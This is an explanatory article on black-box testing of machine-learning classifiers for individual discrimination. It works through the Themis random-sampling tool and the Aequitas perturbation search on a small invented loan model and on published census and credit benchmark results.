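# Black-box testing of machine-learning models for individual discrimination: random sampling, local perturbation and surrogate decision trees

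## What the testers look for and why it is hard to find

Black-box testing for individual discrimination checks whether a machine-learning model would decide differently about a person if only that person's gender, race, age or another protected attribute changed. A protected attribute is an input that should not change the decision. The tester, normally a program, sends the model descriptions of people and reads its decisions. It has no access to how the model reached them, so whether it finds discrimination depends on which descriptions it sends.

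The field is young and sits mostly within software engineering. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 100 papers in their survey *Fairness Testing* and found that 89% of the work had appeared since 2019. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Fairness Testing*, introduced Themis, a tester that draws its inputs at random. Later testers such as Aequitas and Symbolic Generation run much the same check on each input but choose the inputs differently.

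### Individual and group discrimination

A model shows individual discrimination when it decides differently for two inputs that differ only in protected attributes. Each input is a pair (x, z), where x holds the unprotected attributes, such as income, and z holds the protected ones. The model's decision is f(x, z). The input (x, z) is a discriminatory instance if f(x, z′) ≠ f(x, z) for some other protected value z′.

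When a model returns a number, someone has to decide how large a difference counts as discrimination. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) lets the user set a threshold γ and counts an input as discriminatory when |f(I) − f(I′)| > γ. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) treats scores more than 0.05 apart as distinct. This choice affects the results. If changing an applicant's gender moves the score from 0.60 to 0.70 but the application is still approved, a test with a score threshold of 0.05 counts the case as discrimination, while a test that considers only changed decisions does not.

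Group discrimination, by contrast, is a difference in outcome rates between groups. If a lender approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40, the gap is ten percentage points. Rates can be equal even when a program treats the groups differently. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a lending program that approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% with the most savings from another. The approval rates match, but the program applies a different rule to each group. Rates can also differ when a program does not use group membership at all. A program that uses only income and savings will approve older people at a higher rate if they have more of both, even though changing an applicant's age alone never changes its decision.

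That last case shows a limit of the individual test. A model with no ethnicity input passes automatically, even if the applicant's neighbourhood reveals their ethnicity, as Udeshi and colleagues warn it can. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter notion, counterfactual fairness, which also involves changing the attributes that the protected one influences. It requires knowing which attributes influence which others, and most testers don't use it.

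### The pair check

To test an input, the tester keeps every unprotected attribute fixed, tries the other values of the protected attributes, and compares the model's decisions. If any two decisions differ, the input is a discriminatory instance.

Ordinary software testing needs an expected answer to compare with the program's output, but the right answer for a loan application may be unknown. The pair check avoids this problem because it requires only that the two answers agree. Software engineers call this kind of requirement a metamorphic relation. A programmer can test a sine function in the same way, by checking that sin(x) equals sin(π − x), without knowing either value. Chen and colleagues also mention a legal counterpart, situation testing, which looks for pairs of people who are alike except in the protected attribute but received different outcomes. The pair check remains standard.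 *Fairness Invariants* (2026), for example, flips the protected attribute of each record, adjusts any attributes that depend on it, and looks for changed outcomes.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the check raises no false alarms, because any difference between the two decisions meets the definition. The check does not show which decision was wrong.

Fully checking an input takes one query for each combination of protected values. With gender alone, coded as two values, that is two queries. With two genders, five races and nine age bands, it is 2 × 5 × 9 = 90, which is also the number of protected groups that Akash and colleagues give for one of their census benchmarks. A tester can stop as soon as two decisions differ, but it has to try every combination to clear an input, and it ends up clearing most inputs. Many researchers reduce the number of queries by testing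 one protected attribute at a time, as Du and Chen (2025) do in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*. In the example, that takes 14 queries instead of 90: the original input, one other gender, four other races and eight other age bands. However, this shorter check misses any case where the decision changes only when gender and race change together.

### An example loan model

Each search method can be followed by hand on a small invented model. An applicant has an income and a debt, each from 0 to 9, collateral (yes or no), and a gender coded 0 or 1. Without collateral, the model approves the loan if income + gender ≥ 6. With collateral, it approves if debt − gender ≤ 5. Gender 1 therefore has the same effect as one more point of income for applicants without collateral, and one less point of debt for applicants with it.

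| Collateral | Approves gender 0 if | Approves gender 1 if | Decisions differ at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | income ≥ 6 | income ≥ 5 | income = 5, any debt |
| Yes | debt ≤ 5 | debt ≤ 6 | debt = 6, any income |

Leaving gender aside, there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 profiles. Ten have income 5 and no collateral, and another ten have debt 6 and collateral. Gender changes the decision only for these 20 profiles, or 10%.

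Over all profiles, the model approves 50% of applicants with gender 0 and 60% of those with gender 1. The group gap here equals the share of discriminatory instances because every changed decision favours the same gender. If one sign is reversed so that applicants with collateral need debt + gender ≤ 5, the model approves exactly 50% of each gender, but gender still decides the outcome for 10% of profiles. Galhotra and colleagues proved that, in general, the group gap over the full input space can never exceed the share of discriminatory instances, though it can be much smaller.

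Discriminatory instances lie along the edge between approval and refusal, and how to reach that edge depends on the current input. For an applicant with income 3, debt 2 and no collateral, raising income by two points leads to a discriminatory instance, while no change in debt will. If the same applicant has collateral, debt has to rise by four and income is irrelevant. A tester that always changes income will therefore waste its effort on half of all applicants. It needs input-specific guidance, which is information computed for each input about which attribute to change and in which direction.

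### What the tester can see

How easily a tester can get such guidance depends on its access to the model. With label-only access, it sees only "approved" or "refused". The model refuses the applicant with income 3 and no collateral whichever gender is entered, and does the same for one with income 4. The tester can't tell from these answers that the second applicant is closer to the decision boundary.

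Suppose the model also returned a score, the margin by which an applicant passes or misses the threshold. For gender 0, the margin is −3 at income 3 and −2 at income 4, and it does not change with debt. With a few extra queries, the tester would learn which attribute to change and in which direction. A tester with white-box access would not need those queries, because it can read the model's internals, such as its gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each attribute.

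Label-only and score access both count as black-box, and reports of results do not always make clear which one a method used. Papers also differ on what data a black-box tester can use. *Latent Imitator* (2023) lists sample data, the attributes and their possible values, and the list of protected attributes as commonly available to black-box testers, while Chen and colleagues classify methods that examine the training data as white-box. They count 53% of the papers they surveyed as black-box and find this unsurprising, since the systems make sensitive decisions about people and privacy or legal rules often keep their workings closed. *FairLint-DL* (2026) still divides test generators into black-box and white-box.

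### The benchmark data

Researchers in this field usually train a model on a public tabular dataset and test that model. They seldom test a bank's own system. The same three datasets appear in many experiments.

Census Income, usually called Adult, is an extract from the 1994 US census. It has 48,842 records and 14 features, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has 1,000 records and 20 features, according to the repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* page, and the task is to classify customers as good or bad credit risks. Its data probably date from the 1970s, since the repository's page for a related dataset, *South German Credit* (2019), gives that date for its own data. Bank Marketing, which Chen and colleagues list at 30,488 records, is used to predict whether a client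 will subscribe to a deposit, with age as the protected attribute.

Experiments on the same dataset can use different lists of protected attributes. For Adult, Chen and colleagues list sex and race, while Du and Chen add age. Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding a protected attribute never lowers the share of discriminatory instances, so a higher share may simply reflect a longer list.

### How many tries it takes

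A realistic model has too many possible inputs to check them all. Du and Chen put the number at 4.81 × 10⁹ for Adult and 8.85 × 10⁹ for German Credit. At a thousand queries a second, checking every Adult input would take eight weeks. For KDD, a larger census table with 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs, it would take about 130,000 years.

For a tester that draws inputs at random, however, the size of the space is not what matters. What counts is the share p of inputs that are discriminatory. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is

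1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the example loan model, where p = 10%, a 95% chance of finding a discriminatory input takes 29 draws. At p = 1%, it takes 299. The number of draws is roughly 3/p, so if one input in a million is discriminatory, the tester needs about three million draws, each requiring a full pair check.

Real shares seem to lie well above that, at least for the models that researchers have measured. Udeshi and colleagues trained or adopted six income classifiers of kinds common in 2018 and estimated the share for gender alone, which ranged from 0.33% for a support vector machine to 8.84% for a random forest. By the formula, a 95% chance of a first hit takes 907 draws for the support vector machine and 33 for the random forest. Even the larger number of draws requires fewer than 2,000 queries. If testers wanted only a first example, random sampling would have been enough for all six models,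 and there would be little reason to build a more sophisticated method.

### Proving, collecting and measuring

Whether a cleverer search is worthwhile depends on the tester's purpose. One discriminatory instance is enough to show that a model discriminates, however the tester found it. Finding none is harder to interpret. If 299 random draws turn up nothing, discriminatory instances are unlikely to make up 1% or more of the inputs, but they could still make up a smaller share. Akash and colleagues adapt a remark about bugs by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, saying that testing can show that discrimination is present but never that it is absent.

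Developers who want to repair a model need many discriminatory instances. Udeshi and colleagues add some of the instances they find to the training data and retrain the model. Each added instance needs a correct label, which the pair check does not supply. Du and Chen state that fairness testing aims to find as many unique instances as possible. Random sampling is inefficient for this, since at p = 1%, finding a thousand instances takes about 100,000 pair checks. Most testers therefore search in two stages. A global search looks across the whole input space for initial discriminatory instances. A local search then uses each of these as a seed, or starting point, and makes small changes, called perturbations, to its unprotected attributes. The usual measure of performance is the success rate, which is the number of discriminatory instances found divided by the number of distinct inputs tested.

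Measuring how common discrimination is requires an unbiased sample, and a larger one than finding a single case does. Estimating a rate of 10% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,500 random draws. The result also depends on whom the sample represents. Sampling uniformly from all possible inputs includes people who may never apply for a loan, or who could not exist, so Galhotra and colleagues allow for a separate measurement on the population that a system actually serves. Instance generators mostly do not attempt such measurements. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) observes that they typically report that discriminatory instances exist, without quantifying disparities between groups.

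A high success rate cannot replace such a measurement. If a local search on the example loan model starts at income 5 with no collateral and changes only debt, all ten profiles it visits are discriminatory. Its success rate is 100%, although the true share of discriminatory profiles in the model is 10%.

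## Themis: random sampling to measure how often a model discriminates

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis to measure the share of possible inputs that are discriminatory instances, which they call the causal discrimination score. An older tool, FairTest, computed discrimination scores from handwritten tests. Themis generates its own tests, and Galhotra and colleagues knew of no earlier program that did this for causal discrimination. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) describes Themis as the first work on fairness testing known to its authors.

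The user gives Themis the program to test, a schema (a list of the input attributes and their possible values), the protected attributes to test, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis works with categories, so the user has to divide numerical attributes such as age into bands. Wide bands can hide discrimination. If the schema has only "under 40" and "over 40", Themis may not detect that a model changes its decisions at 60.

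### The sampling algorithm

To compute a causal score, Themis repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a value for every attribute, uniformly at random from the schema.
2. Query the model on this input, unless a cache of earlier results already holds the answer.
3. Complete the pair check with the other combinations of protected values, again using the cache where possible, and count a hit as soon as a decision differs.
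4. Update p, the number of hits divided by r, the number of inputs drawn so far. Once r has passed a set minimum, compute the margin of error and stop if it is small enough.

A separate maximum on r ends the run if the margin never gets that small.

Suppose Themis tests the example loan model with gender as the protected attribute, and first draws an applicant with income 3, debt 2, no collateral and gender 0. The model rejects this applicant and does so again when Themis switches the gender to 1, so p is 0/1. The second applicant has income 5, debt 8, no collateral and gender 1. The model approves this applicant but rejects the same applicant with gender 0, so Themis records a hit and p becomes 1/2. With more draws, p settles near the true share of 10%.

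The cache saves queries when a draw repeats an earlier one. The loan model has only 200 profiles, so 139 random draws will contain about 100 different ones, and Themis needs about 200 queries instead of 278. Themis still counts a repeated draw towards r, because leaving it out would distort the sample. Repeats are rarer in larger input spaces, but the cache also lets Themis reuse results when it computes another score for the same model.

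Themis can also compute a group discrimination score. It fixes the protected attributes at one combination of values, draws the other attributes at random, and records how often the model approves. It repeats this for every other combination, and the score is the highest approval rate minus the lowest.

### When the sampling stops

Themis stops when

z · √(p(1 − p)/r) < ε,

where ε is the margin of error that the user accepts and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). The left-hand side is the usual estimate of how far a sampled proportion may lie from the true one. For the loan model, with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the condition becomes r > 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3, so Themis needs 139 samples. The user then learns that gender changes the decision for 10% of profiles, give or take five percentage points. The most demanding case is p = 0.5, which takes 385 samples.

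This formula is based on Wald's interval, which relies on a normal approximation. Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017), in *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, note that the interval performs poorly when r·p(1 − p) is small. It works well when hits are common. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, simulated the same stopping rule with a true share of 50% and a margin of one percentage point. The estimate fell within the margin in 94.8% of runs, close to the intended 95%.

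Another problem with checking the margin after every draw is that runs that underestimate the share tend to end sooner, before later draws can correct them. If the running estimate for the loan model is 5%, Themis can stop after 73 samples, but if it is 15%, Themis has to continue to 196. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) identifies the underlying mistake in an earlier statistical method, which assumed that an interval designed for a fixed sample size keeps its stated confidence when sampling stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

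### Samples without a single hit

The stopping rule fails most clearly when discrimination is rare. If the sample contains no hits, p is 0 and so is the computed error, however few inputs Themis has drawn. Themis then stops as soon as the rule allows and reports a score of zero.

If the minimum is 30 samples, 30 draws contain no discriminatory inputs about 4% of the time for the loan model. For the support vector machine in which Udeshi and colleagues estimated that 0.33% of inputs are discriminatory, this happens 91% of the time, so most runs would report no discrimination.

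An estimate of zero is within five points of 0.33%, so in that case Themis has technically met the user's margin. Wu and Kawai saw the same effect with a true share of 1%, a margin of one point and a minimum of 30 samples. About 74% of runs had no hits in the first 30 draws and stopped there. The estimates met the margin in 99.8% of runs, but only because zero is within one point of 1%.

If the true share is just above 5%, an estimate of zero is wrong by more than the permitted five points. At a true share of 6%, 30 draws contain no hits, and so give an estimate of zero, 16% of the time. A 95% confidence level allows errors that large in only 5% of runs.

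A sample without hits still gives an upper limit on the share. A 95% chance of a hit takes about 3/p draws, so if n draws produce none, the share is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Medical researchers use this "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes, for side effects that do not occur in a trial. In a fairness test, 30 draws without a hit mean only that the share is probably below 10%. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

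With a minimum of 60 samples, a zero result would be consistent with a five-point margin. A more cautious tester could fix the sample size in advance using Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the true share is. For the same margin and confidence, it requires 738 samples, about five times as many as Themis needs for the loan model.

With either change, a margin of error of five percentage points is still too wide to measure a share of 0.33%. Estimating that share to within a tenth of its value would take about 116,000 draws, whereas 907 draws give a 95% chance of at least one hit.

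### Searching for the attributes that matter

Themis can also search for sets of attributes that affect decisions by more than a chosen threshold, which is useful when the user does not know in advance which attributes to test. This search can be large, since 13 attributes can form 8,191 sets. Themis reduces the work by using the fact that adding an attribute to a set cannot lower either score.

For the causal score, suppose changing an applicant's gender changes the decision. If Themis may vary both gender and race, it can still change gender alone. Every discriminatory instance for gender is therefore also one for gender and race together, and there may be others that require changing race.

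The group score cannot fall either, because splitting a group never narrows the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates. For example, the approval rate for all women is an average of the rates for women of each race, so at least one of those rates must be equal to or above the average, and at least one must be equal to or below it.

Themis tests single attributes first, then pairs, then sets of three. Once a set exceeds the threshold, all larger sets that contain it must too, so Themis skips them. If race alone has a causal score of 80% and the threshold is 75%, Themis doesn't need to test race with gender or race with age. The search returns only the smallest sets that exceed the threshold.

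Galhotra and colleagues measured how much pruning reduced the number of tests, using a threshold of 75%, a confidence level of 99% and a margin of 0.05. The average reduction was a factor of 148 for causal scores and 2,849 for group scores. A few very large reductions dominate these averages, and the geometric means, which are less sensitive to extremes, are 26.4 and 151. In one causal search the number of tests fell from 205,000 to 279, while in others it fell by less than a fifth.

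Pruning helps most when a model discriminates heavily, because small sets then exceed the threshold early in the search. Lowering the threshold has a similar effect. For one credit model, the number of tests fell from 3,413 at a threshold of 70% to 10 at 60%. The second number needs some caution, because a score of 60% takes more than 600 samples to establish at 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05. If those settings still applied, ten tests could satisfy the stopping rule only if the sampled inputs were all hits or all misses, since the computed error is then zero.

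The proof of monotonicity also applies to exact scores, but Themis only estimates them. If it overestimates a score that is just below the threshold, it may skip larger sets that it should have tested. Pruning also doesn't reduce the testing needed when a user wants only a single score for gender.

### What Themis found in 20 models

Galhotra and colleagues applied Themis to 20 models trained on the Adult and German Credit data. Twelve came from four methods that other researchers had designed to reduce discrimination, each trained in three configurations. The other eight used standard machine-learning methods with no fairness constraint. A selection of the scores for the Adult models shows how differently the two measures can behave:

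| Model | Trained to be fair on | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Gender | Gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Decision tree | Gender | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes | Race | Race | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Naive Bayes | Race | Gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression | Race | Gender | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Logistic regression | None | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

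The decision tree trained to be fair on gender shows almost no discrimination by the group measure, but changing gender alone changes its prediction for 11.27% of inputs. If both scores are accurate, the change favours one gender for about 5.9% of inputs and the other for about 5.4%, so the effects nearly cancel in the overall rates.

*Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates a later version of the tool on a small loan program in which racial differences cancel out completely in the overall approval rates. The program approves green and orange applicants who earn more than $50,000. It approves applicants of other races who earn up to $50,000 or more than $100,000. If the three income brackets are equally likely, every race has an approval rate of two thirds. But changing only an applicant's race can change the decision in both lower brackets, so the exact causal score is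 66.7%. The tool measured 66.9%. It also lists the pairs of applicants behind the score, such as an approved orange applicant and an otherwise identical blue applicant who was refused, so a developer can trace where the decisions diverge.

The table also shows that training a model to be fair on one attribute does not prevent it from discriminating on others. The naive Bayes model's prediction almost never changes with race, but it changes with gender for about a third of inputs. Galhotra and colleagues suggest that avoiding discrimination on one attribute may create it on another. They found no clear evidence that the fairness methods did better overall than the standard ones, which typically had lower discrimination scores, except for logistic regression.

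This comparison puts the fairness methods at some disadvantage. Their designers mostly aimed to reduce group differences, while Themis also measured individual discrimination, using random combinations of attributes instead of real people.

Scores rise quickly when Themis varies several attributes together. For the decision tree, the causal score is 11.2% for gender, 52.5% for gender and race, and 77.2% for gender, race and marital status. The highest score in the study is 98.1%, for country of birth and race together in a model with no fairness constraint. This means that for almost every sampled input, at least one other combination of country and race would change the prediction. Because there are many combinations, the score could be this high even if most of them left the prediction unchanged.

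### Group scores that are too high

A group score can never exceed the causal score for the same attributes, but the reported group score is higher in seven of the study's 32 comparisons. The table above includes two of these, the naive Bayes model (group 35.20%, causal 34.50%) and the logistic regression trained to be fair on race (group 8.90%, causal 7.20%).

The exact scores cannot behave this way. Each profile in the group with the highest approval rate can be matched with an otherwise identical profile in the group with the lowest. If the rates differ by ten percentage points, the decisions must differ in at least 10% of these pairs, and every pair with different decisions counts towards the causal score.

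Themis, however, estimates the two scores from different samples. A group score is the difference between two estimated rates, each with its own error. If both rates have a margin of error of five points, their difference has a margin of about seven. The group score also tends to be too high. If a model approves 50% of each of five racial groups, the true gap is zero, but in samples of 385 per group, the highest and lowest rates will differ by about six points on average by chance alone.

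The samples in the study were probably larger than this, because one causal score is 0.05%, and a nonzero score that small requires more than 1,800 draws. Even with 2,000 draws per group and approval rates near 50%, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about three points. The largest excess in the seven comparisons is 1.7 points, so sampling error could explain them all. The decision tree's two gender scores differ by almost 11 points, which is too much for sampling error to explain.

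Several models have gender scores below 0.01%, and Galhotra and colleagues conclude that Themis can verify that many of the models do not discriminate on race or gender. Random sampling can't prove that. If Themis drew 2,000 inputs and found no discrimination, for instance, the result would show with 95% confidence that the model discriminates on at most about 0.15% of inputs, but not that it never discriminates.

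### Possible inputs and real applicants

Uniform sampling gives every combination of values in the schema the same weight. Yu (2023), in *FairLay-ML*, used Themis to check repairs to unfair models and noted that such a sample is unlikely to match the real population. For the lender in the example, Themis reports 10% whoever applies. If every applicant has no collateral and an income of 7 or more, gender never affects a real applicant. If 30% of applicants have no collateral and an income of exactly 5, gender affects at least 30% of them.

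Themis separately measures discrimination on a system's own population, which Galhotra and colleagues call apparent discrimination. The user supplies the inputs for this measurement, such as records of past applicants. Themis gives no confidence level for the result because it depends on how well those inputs represent the people the system will evaluate. A user without such records can still learn from the uniform score how widely the model depends on gender across the inputs the schema allows, but not how many customers this affects.

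Uniform sampling also draws each instance independently of the ones before it, so finding a discriminatory instance does not help Themis find the next one.

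## Aequitas: random perturbation around cases already found

Aequitas, which Udeshi and colleagues introduced in 2018, first samples inputs at random, as Themis does, and then makes small changes to the discriminatory ones to find more. The search needs only the model's output labels.

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) describe an unrelated toolkit, also called Aequitas, from the University of Chicago. It compares groups, for example by how often a model wrongly flags people of each race. The user uploads data from the system under audit, and the toolkit produces a report without generating test inputs or running pair checks.

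### Why discriminatory instances should cluster

Udeshi and colleagues assume that most models are robust, meaning that a small change to an input rarely changes the output much. Suppose A and B are applicants who differ only in gender, and the model approves A but refuses B. Raising the debt of both by one gives A₁ and B₁. If the model is robust around both points, it still approves A₁ and refuses B₁, so A₁ is a discriminatory instance too.

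This works only if both decisions stay the same, which is less certain near the boundary between approval and refusal, where discriminatory instances tend to lie. In the example loan model, take an applicant with income 5, debt 2 and no collateral. Changing the debt to 1 or 3 gives another discriminatory instance. Changing the income to 4 or 6, or adding collateral, does not. So two of the five neighbours (40%) are discriminatory, compared with 10% of all profiles.

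Clusters are wider when the protected attribute has a stronger effect. If gender 1 counted as three extra points of income instead of one, gender would change the decision at incomes 3, 4 and 5. A search that started at income 4 could then move one step in either direction and still find a discriminatory instance.

### The two search phases

The global search draws inputs uniformly at random, runs the pair check on each, and keeps the discriminatory ones as seeds. The Aequitas script for one variant, *Aequitas_Fully_Directed_Sklearn.py*, makes 2,000 draws. That would give about 177 seeds for the random forest that Udeshi and colleagues tested, where 8.84% of inputs were discriminatory, but about seven for a model where 0.33% were.

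The local search then takes each seed in turn and repeats these steps:

1. Choose an unprotected attribute. At the start, all are equally likely.
2. Add −1 or +1 to its value. At the start, both are equally likely.
3. Run the pair check on the changed input and save it if it is discriminatory.
4. Update the probabilities used in steps 1 and 2, if the variant does so, and continue from the changed input.

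In the published algorithm, the search continues from the changed input even if that input is not discriminatory, rather than returning to the last discriminatory instance. The released scripts make 1,000 moves from each seed. Users can also stop a run after a set time or once it has found enough discriminatory instances.

### How the three variants choose their moves

Aequitas comes in three variants, which differ only in how they update the probabilities. Let s(a) be the probability of choosing attribute a, and d(a) the probability of changing it by −1 instead of +1. With three unprotected attributes, as in the loan model, each s(a) starts at 1/3 and each d(a) at 0.5.

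*Aequitas random* never changes these values. *Aequitas semi-directed* updates d(a) after every move, by a step that Udeshi and colleagues set to 0.001:

- d(a) rises by 0.001 after a hit with −1 or a miss with +1.
- d(a) falls by 0.001 after a miss with −1 or a hit with +1.

A direction that produces a discriminatory instance thus becomes slightly more likely for that attribute, and one that fails becomes slightly less likely. *Aequitas fully directed* does the same and also updates the probability of choosing each attribute. When it finds a discriminatory instance, it adds 0.001 to s(a) and divides all the s values by their sum so that they again add up to 1. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

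The following table traces four possible moves of the fully directed variant, starting from the applicant with income 5, debt 2 and no collateral.

| Move | Income | Debt | Discriminatory? | New d for the changed attribute | s for income / debt / collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 5 | 2 | Yes | – | 0.3333 / 0.3333 / 0.3333 |
| Debt +1 | 5 | 3 | Yes | Debt: 0.499 | 0.3330 / 0.3340 / 0.3330 |
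| Income +1 | 6 | 3 | No | Income: 0.501 | No change |
| Debt +1 | 6 | 4 | No | Debt: 0.500 | No change |
| Income −1 | 5 | 4 | Yes | Income: 0.502 | 0.3337 / 0.3337 / 0.3327 |

The third move misses because the income is still 6, not because the debt has gone up. The update rule still makes raising debt less likely, which cancels the adjustment from the first move. The fourth move makes lowering income more likely, although the same change would miss at income 5. The right direction depends on the applicant, but Aequitas keeps one set of probabilities for all applicants.

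### Steps that are too large or too small

Udeshi and colleagues warn that users need to experiment with the size of the updates. If it is too large, the search may overshoot and never explore some discriminatory region, while if it is too small, the two directed variants behave much like the random one. They tried several values before their results stabilised.

If lowering debt revealed discrimination five times in a row in the loan model, a step of 0.1 would raise d(debt) from 0.5 to 1. The search would then only lower debt until a test found no discrimination, even though higher debts are just as likely to reveal it for an applicant with income 5 and no collateral.

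With a step of 0.001, the same shift takes 500 hits. The scripts use 13 attributes, so 1,000 moves from a single seed change each attribute about 77 times and can shift a direction probability by only about 0.08. The algorithm does not reset the probabilities between seeds, so larger shifts have to build up over many seeds.

### What happens after a miss

According to Udeshi and colleagues, even Aequitas random does better than sampling the whole input space because it searches a region that already contains discriminatory inputs. But the published algorithm doesn't keep the search in that region. Each move is as likely as its reverse, so if the search ignores moves beyond the allowed range, a long enough walk visits every profile equally often. In the loan model, the share of visits to discriminatory profiles falls towards 10%, the same as for random sampling. The advantage lasts longer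 on census data, which has more attributes and values, so the walk takes longer to drift away.

A simple remedy is to return to the last discriminatory instance whenever a change fails. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a local search that does this while making the same random changes of −1 or +1. Starting from income 5 and no collateral in the loan model, such a search would eventually find all 20 discriminatory profiles while testing 74 of the 200, a success rate of 27%. It can cross between applicants with and without collateral at income 5 and debt 6, where both are discriminatory.

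The released Aequitas scripts also tend to return to a hit after a miss, unlike the published algorithm. They run the walk with basinhopping, a routine from the SciPy library that looks for low values and often rejects moves to higher ones. In *Aequitas_Semi_Directed_Sklearn.py*, a hit has the value 0 and a miss the value 1, so with default settings the search accepts a move from a hit to a miss about 37% of the time. In the fully directed script, a miss has the value 2, which lowers this to about 14%.

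The fully directed script also appears to reverse the update rule. It adds the two decisions of a pair, each coded −1 or +1, and takes the absolute value, which is 0 if the decisions differ and 2 if they agree. Basinhopping correctly searches for zeros, but the code that updates the probabilities counts any nonzero value as a hit, so it raises the probabilities of attributes and directions that lead to misses. The semi-directed script follows the published rule.

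If these scripts produced the published results, the update rule described in the paper cannot explain the fully directed variant's lead. Part of the lead may come from the variant's stronger tendency to return to known cases.

### Results on six classifiers

Udeshi and colleagues trained their six income classifiers on about 32,000 census records, then ran Aequitas on them with gender as the only protected attribute. One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) that other researchers had designed to be fair. The other five used standard methods, including an ensemble that combined a random forest with a decision tree. The table shows the percentage of generated inputs that were discriminatory and the minutes needed to find 10,000 such inputs.

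| Classifier | Random sampling | Aequitas random | Semi-directed | Fully directed | Minutes, random sampling | Minutes, fully directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45% | 39.4% | 65.2% | 70.32% | 26.5 | 3.8 |
| Plain SVM | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.57% | 1.22% | 119.3 | 36.5 |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.15% | 2.39% | 2.90% | 102.6 | 3.5 |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.31% | 21.72% | 34.98% | 159.4 | 19.1 |
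| Decision tree | 0.49% | 2.33% | 2.89% | 6.65% | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble | 8.23% | 22.34% | 36.08% | 37.9% | 106.1 | 16.5 |

The fully directed variant had the highest success rate on every classifier, on average 9.6 times that of random sampling. Most of the gain came from searching near known cases. On the fair SVM, Aequitas random raised the success rate by a factor of 11, and the fully directed variant raised it by a further factor of 1.8. The first factor was also larger for the other five classifiers.

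On the plain SVM, almost 99% of the inputs that the fully directed variant generated were still not discriminatory. A low initial share of discriminatory inputs only partly explains such differences. The random forest's share is more than twice the fair SVM's, yet Aequitas succeeded only half as often on it. The fair SVM's discriminatory inputs probably form larger connected regions, which a walk in small steps is less likely to leave.

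The fully directed variant reduced the time to find 10,000 instances by 83% on average. The time did not fall in proportion to the rise in success rate. On the neural network, the success rate rose about eightfold while the time fell by a factor of 30. On the fair SVM, the success rate rose twentyfold but the time fell by a factor of seven. The times include running the model and generating the inputs, so they also depend on the code's efficiency.

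Aequitas had higher success rates in later experiments on neural networks than the 2.9% in the table. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports an average of 20.6% for Aequitas's local search. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) reports 18.22% for Aequitas, less than half the rate of a method that uses gradients.

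### Success rate and coverage

Aequitas's 70% success rate on the fair SVM is the share of its generated inputs that were discriminatory, about 251,000 of 357,375. Udeshi and colleagues estimated by random sampling that 3.86% of all possible inputs to this model are discriminatory. If that share holds for the 4.81 × 10⁹ possible Adult inputs that Du and Chen count, there are about 186 million discriminatory inputs, and Aequitas found roughly one in 740 of them.

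The size of the input space in this experiment is uncertain. Udeshi and colleagues list it as 10⁶, but 3.86% of that is 38,600, far fewer than the number of instances they report. Either the space was larger or the count includes repeats. The released scripts count each input once, which suggests the space was larger.

The instances that Aequitas finds also tend to resemble each other. If a walk changes each attribute about 77 times, with increases and decreases equally likely, an attribute typically ends about nine units from its starting value. For an attribute with 100 possible values, such a walk does not reach most of the range. A thousand instances from one seed may therefore all describe similar people.

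Aequitas can easily miss discriminatory regions that contain no seed. If a separate region makes up 0.01% of the input space, 2,000 random draws will miss it 82% of the time, and the local search can then reach it only by drifting there. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022), better seeds raised the average number of discriminatory instances that Aequitas found from 123 to 3,225.

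Quan and colleagues measured the trade-off between more seeds and longer local searches on three gradient-based testers. They kept the total at 100,000 local moves but switched from 100 seeds with 1,000 moves each to 500 seeds with 200 moves each. All three testers found between 56% and 61% more instances. In another comparison, their own tester found 72,729 instances that none of these three had found, and only 259 that the others had also found. A large collection from one tester can leave out most of what another would find.

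Udeshi and colleagues also say that if Aequitas finds nothing, the model is fair with high probability. Only the global search supports this conclusion, because the local search can't start until the global search finds a discriminatory input. As with Themis, after 2,000 draws without a discriminatory input, the share of such inputs could still be up to about 0.15%, nearly half of what Udeshi and colleagues estimated for the plain SVM.

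### Retraining the model

Aequitas can also use the instances it finds to retrain the model. This takes more than black-box access, because the user needs the original training data and a way to train the model again. The procedure works in rounds:

1. Pick a random percentage, between 1% and 2% in the first round, between 2% and 4% in the second, and so on, with the range doubling each time.
2. Choose discriminatory instances at random, up to that percentage of the size of the training set, and add them to the original training data.
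3. Train a new model on the combined data.
4. Estimate the share of discriminatory inputs for the new model and for the current one by random sampling.
5. If the new model has the lower estimate, keep it and start another round. Otherwise, stop and return the current model.

The procedure also stops if the percentage exceeds 100%. It starts with small additions because the generated inputs do not follow the distribution of the real data. Adding all of them at once could make the training set resemble the search output more than the population.

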